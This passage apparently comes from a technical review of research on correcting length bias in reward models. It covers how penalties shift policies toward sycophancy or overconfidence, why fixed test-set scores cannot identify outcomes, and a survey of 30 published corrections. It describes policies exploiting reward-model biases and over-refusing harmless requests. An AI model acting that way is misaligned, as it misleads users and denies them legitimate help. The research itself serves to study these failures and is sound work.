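The correlation between length and sycophancy seems to be positive in some settings and negative in others. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95 percent interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the post. By the formula above, a length penalty should increase sycophancy in this setting.

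In the GRPO experiment, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers under pushback did not clearly rise. But giving in to pushback may be only loosely related to endorsing someone's behaviour. Even on the Reddit posts, the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault were not reliably associated with answer length.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which length bias and sycophancy seem to be positively correlated. A policy trained to exploit one of these in a reward model also showed more of the other. In that setting, correcting for length might also reduce sycophancy.

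### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check how true quality changed and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed. A feature counts as unwanted if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed.

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
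|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They classify the strongest GRPO penalty as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and stated confidence as the other unwanted feature. If the rise in confidence turned out to be noise, the same result would count as overcorrection.

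Substitution is defined more broadly than the word suggests, because any change in another unwanted feature counts, even a decrease. In the example with a positive correlation, correcting for length also makes the policy less overconfident. Although most people would welcome that change, under these definitions the result counts as a contaminated success if quality improves and as substitution if it does not.

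Measured changes are never exactly zero, so by default the researchers ignore those within statistical error. Larger experiments have smaller errors, so they more often detect a change in some other feature, even one too small to matter. The researchers also allow a threshold based on the size of the change, which would avoid this problem.

Overcorrection can occur because the length correction is too strong or because it removes something useful, such as the detail that often comes with length. Lamparth and colleagues propose distinguishing these causes by applying only part of the correction. If some weaker version improves quality over the uncorrected policy, the full correction was too strong. If no version does, the correction removed something useful.

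### Why scores on a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring its accuracy or its correlation with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the test set.

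The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set with four starting models. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. Since the reward model and the test answers stay the same, so does any score computed from them. The starting models differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their own answers, and these correlations determine what the trained policies do. The table shows the results with a KL coefficient of 1.

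| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The value 0.25 is only an example, since the proof works for any small positive correlation. Confidence falls in the substitution case, so "substitution" is again a loose term, but the proof doesn't depend on confidence falling. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead, confidence rises by 0.5, and the test scores still can't reveal the change.

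The theorem shows that the same test scores are compatible with all four outcomes, but it doesn't show that the outcomes are equally likely, so the scores can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-n policies and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained with PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict policy quality, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to noticeably different policies.

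There is an exception when the test answers come from the starting model and the developer knows $\beta$. Weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ then estimates what the trained policy would do. Developers most need this estimate when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, but it becomes unreliable in those cases.

Ranking accuracy also does not detect changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but in the two-feature example it doubles how far the policy moves. Corrections often change this scale. When the two features have a correlation of +0.5, removing the length weight lowers the reward's standard deviation from 1.73 to 1. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask developers to report this standard deviation before and after a correction.

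The choice of test set can also affect the correction. In one simulation, the reward for length follows a curve, so the estimated weight on length depends on how long the test answers are. On average-length answers, the estimate was 1.0, and removing it lowered quality by 0.10. On much shorter answers, the estimate was −1.4, so removing it increased the reward for length, which happened to raise quality by 0.14.

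Developers need to measure the policies' own answers to identify the outcome. They can train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare their answers for quality, length, confidence, sycophancy and any other feature of concern. This comparison is sufficient by a second theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions because they use the same measurements.

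In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to choose which features to track. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who used MMLU to measure quality and didn't track confidence would have seen only shorter answers with no drop in MMLU score. Even a long list of features can rule out substitution only among the features on it.

Best-of-n sampling shows which answers a reward model would select, so testing a correction doesn't always require a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models from different families, because the outcome can depend on which one is used.

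### Published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also draw on the best-of-64 comparison between Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and the removal of a length direction from *One Bias After Another*. The curve had almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length when pooled across all prompts, but not among answers to the same prompt. The next table shows the curve's effect on each reward model, with correlations measured among the 64 answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate compares answers chosen after the correction with those chosen before it, so 50 percent means no difference.

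| Reward model | Correlation with length, chat | Win rate, chat | Correlation with length, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
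| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

With the four newer reward models, the curve created or strengthened a preference for shorter answers in chat and for longer ones in mathematics. On chat prompts, two reward models chose significantly worse answers than before and three chose slightly better ones, though the difference for Skywork-Llama-8B was not significant. All these differences were under 2 points. The largest loss was in mathematics, where AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

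Removing a length direction worked better overall than the fitted curve, though not for AllenAI-Llama-8B in chat. Lamparth and Fein, who made the comparison, had helped develop the direction-removal method. They applied the fitted curve at one standard strength to all five reward models. This matches the original implementation, but Huang and colleagues had found that a somewhat higher strength worked best on RewardBench, and tuning might have changed the results.

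These results show that a correction can pass its own test and still make a reward model choose worse answers. They don't show substitution, because the researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or other features in the chosen answers. The theorem isn't needed to explain the results either, because a fixed test set with several answers per prompt would have revealed the remaining preferences for length. The main problem was that the original check mixed answers to different prompts.

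### A survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including most of the length corrections for DPO and reward models. None reported enough evidence to establish success by their definition:

- For five works, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. In two of these cases, the evidence comes only from the best-of-64 re-evaluation.
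- Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure a stated list of other unwanted features.
- The remaining thirteen did not isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of a policy's answers.

No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, which matters because reward models are known to penalize hedging. The lack of evidence that a length penalty succeeded does not mean that it failed, and the standard for success is high. Even a study in which human judges rated the shorter answers as better would not meet it unless the study also showed that no other unwanted feature had changed.

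Some of the five failures are also debatable. Singhal and colleagues' balanced training pairs made PPO's answers worse on RLCD but better on Stack. The evidence that Park and colleagues' length penalty failed is a drop in win rate on Reddit summaries, from about 56 to 45 percent, at the smallest value of $\beta$. Park and colleagues called their differences statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one is significant.

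With 256 answers per policy, an 11-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports the newer reading. But the drop comes from one of several settings, each with a single training run, and the judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour longer answers.

### Other evidence for and against substitution

The closest thing to a replication predates the GRPO experiment. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied Singhal and colleagues' PPO length penalty to three newer language models. The penalized policies' win rates still fell late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed to overcautious refusals that the penalty did not address. They gave examples of the refusals but did not compare their frequency with that of an unpenalized policy, so the refusals may have occurred without the penalty. Excessive caution is almost the opposite of the overconfidence in the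 GRPO experiment. If both results are examples of substitution, developers can't assume that the same feature will grow each time.

Lamparth and colleagues cite image-classification research in which a classifier trained to stop relying on one known shortcut relied more on another that the researchers had not corrected. This makes a similar substitution plausible in reward models, but classifiers are not trained against a learned reward with a KL penalty.

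Controlling length did no measurable harm in many other experiments, including one by Weng and colleagues. They rewarded brevity only in above-average answers, whereas the GRPO penalty applied equally to good and bad ones. A policy could therefore reduce the GRPO penalty by writing short, poor answers, which may help explain the different results. But the two experiments used different models and tests, and Weng and colleagues did not measure stated confidence.

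Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs designed to separate real quality from surface features. After DPO with a reward model trained this way, the policy's length-controlled win rate was 59.9 percent, compared with 52.4 percent with an uncorrected one, and its answers were about 4 percent shorter.

In a separate best-of-n test, the corrected reward model increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Even this could count as contamination under the strict definition, but most developers would accept it for a similar gain in quality.
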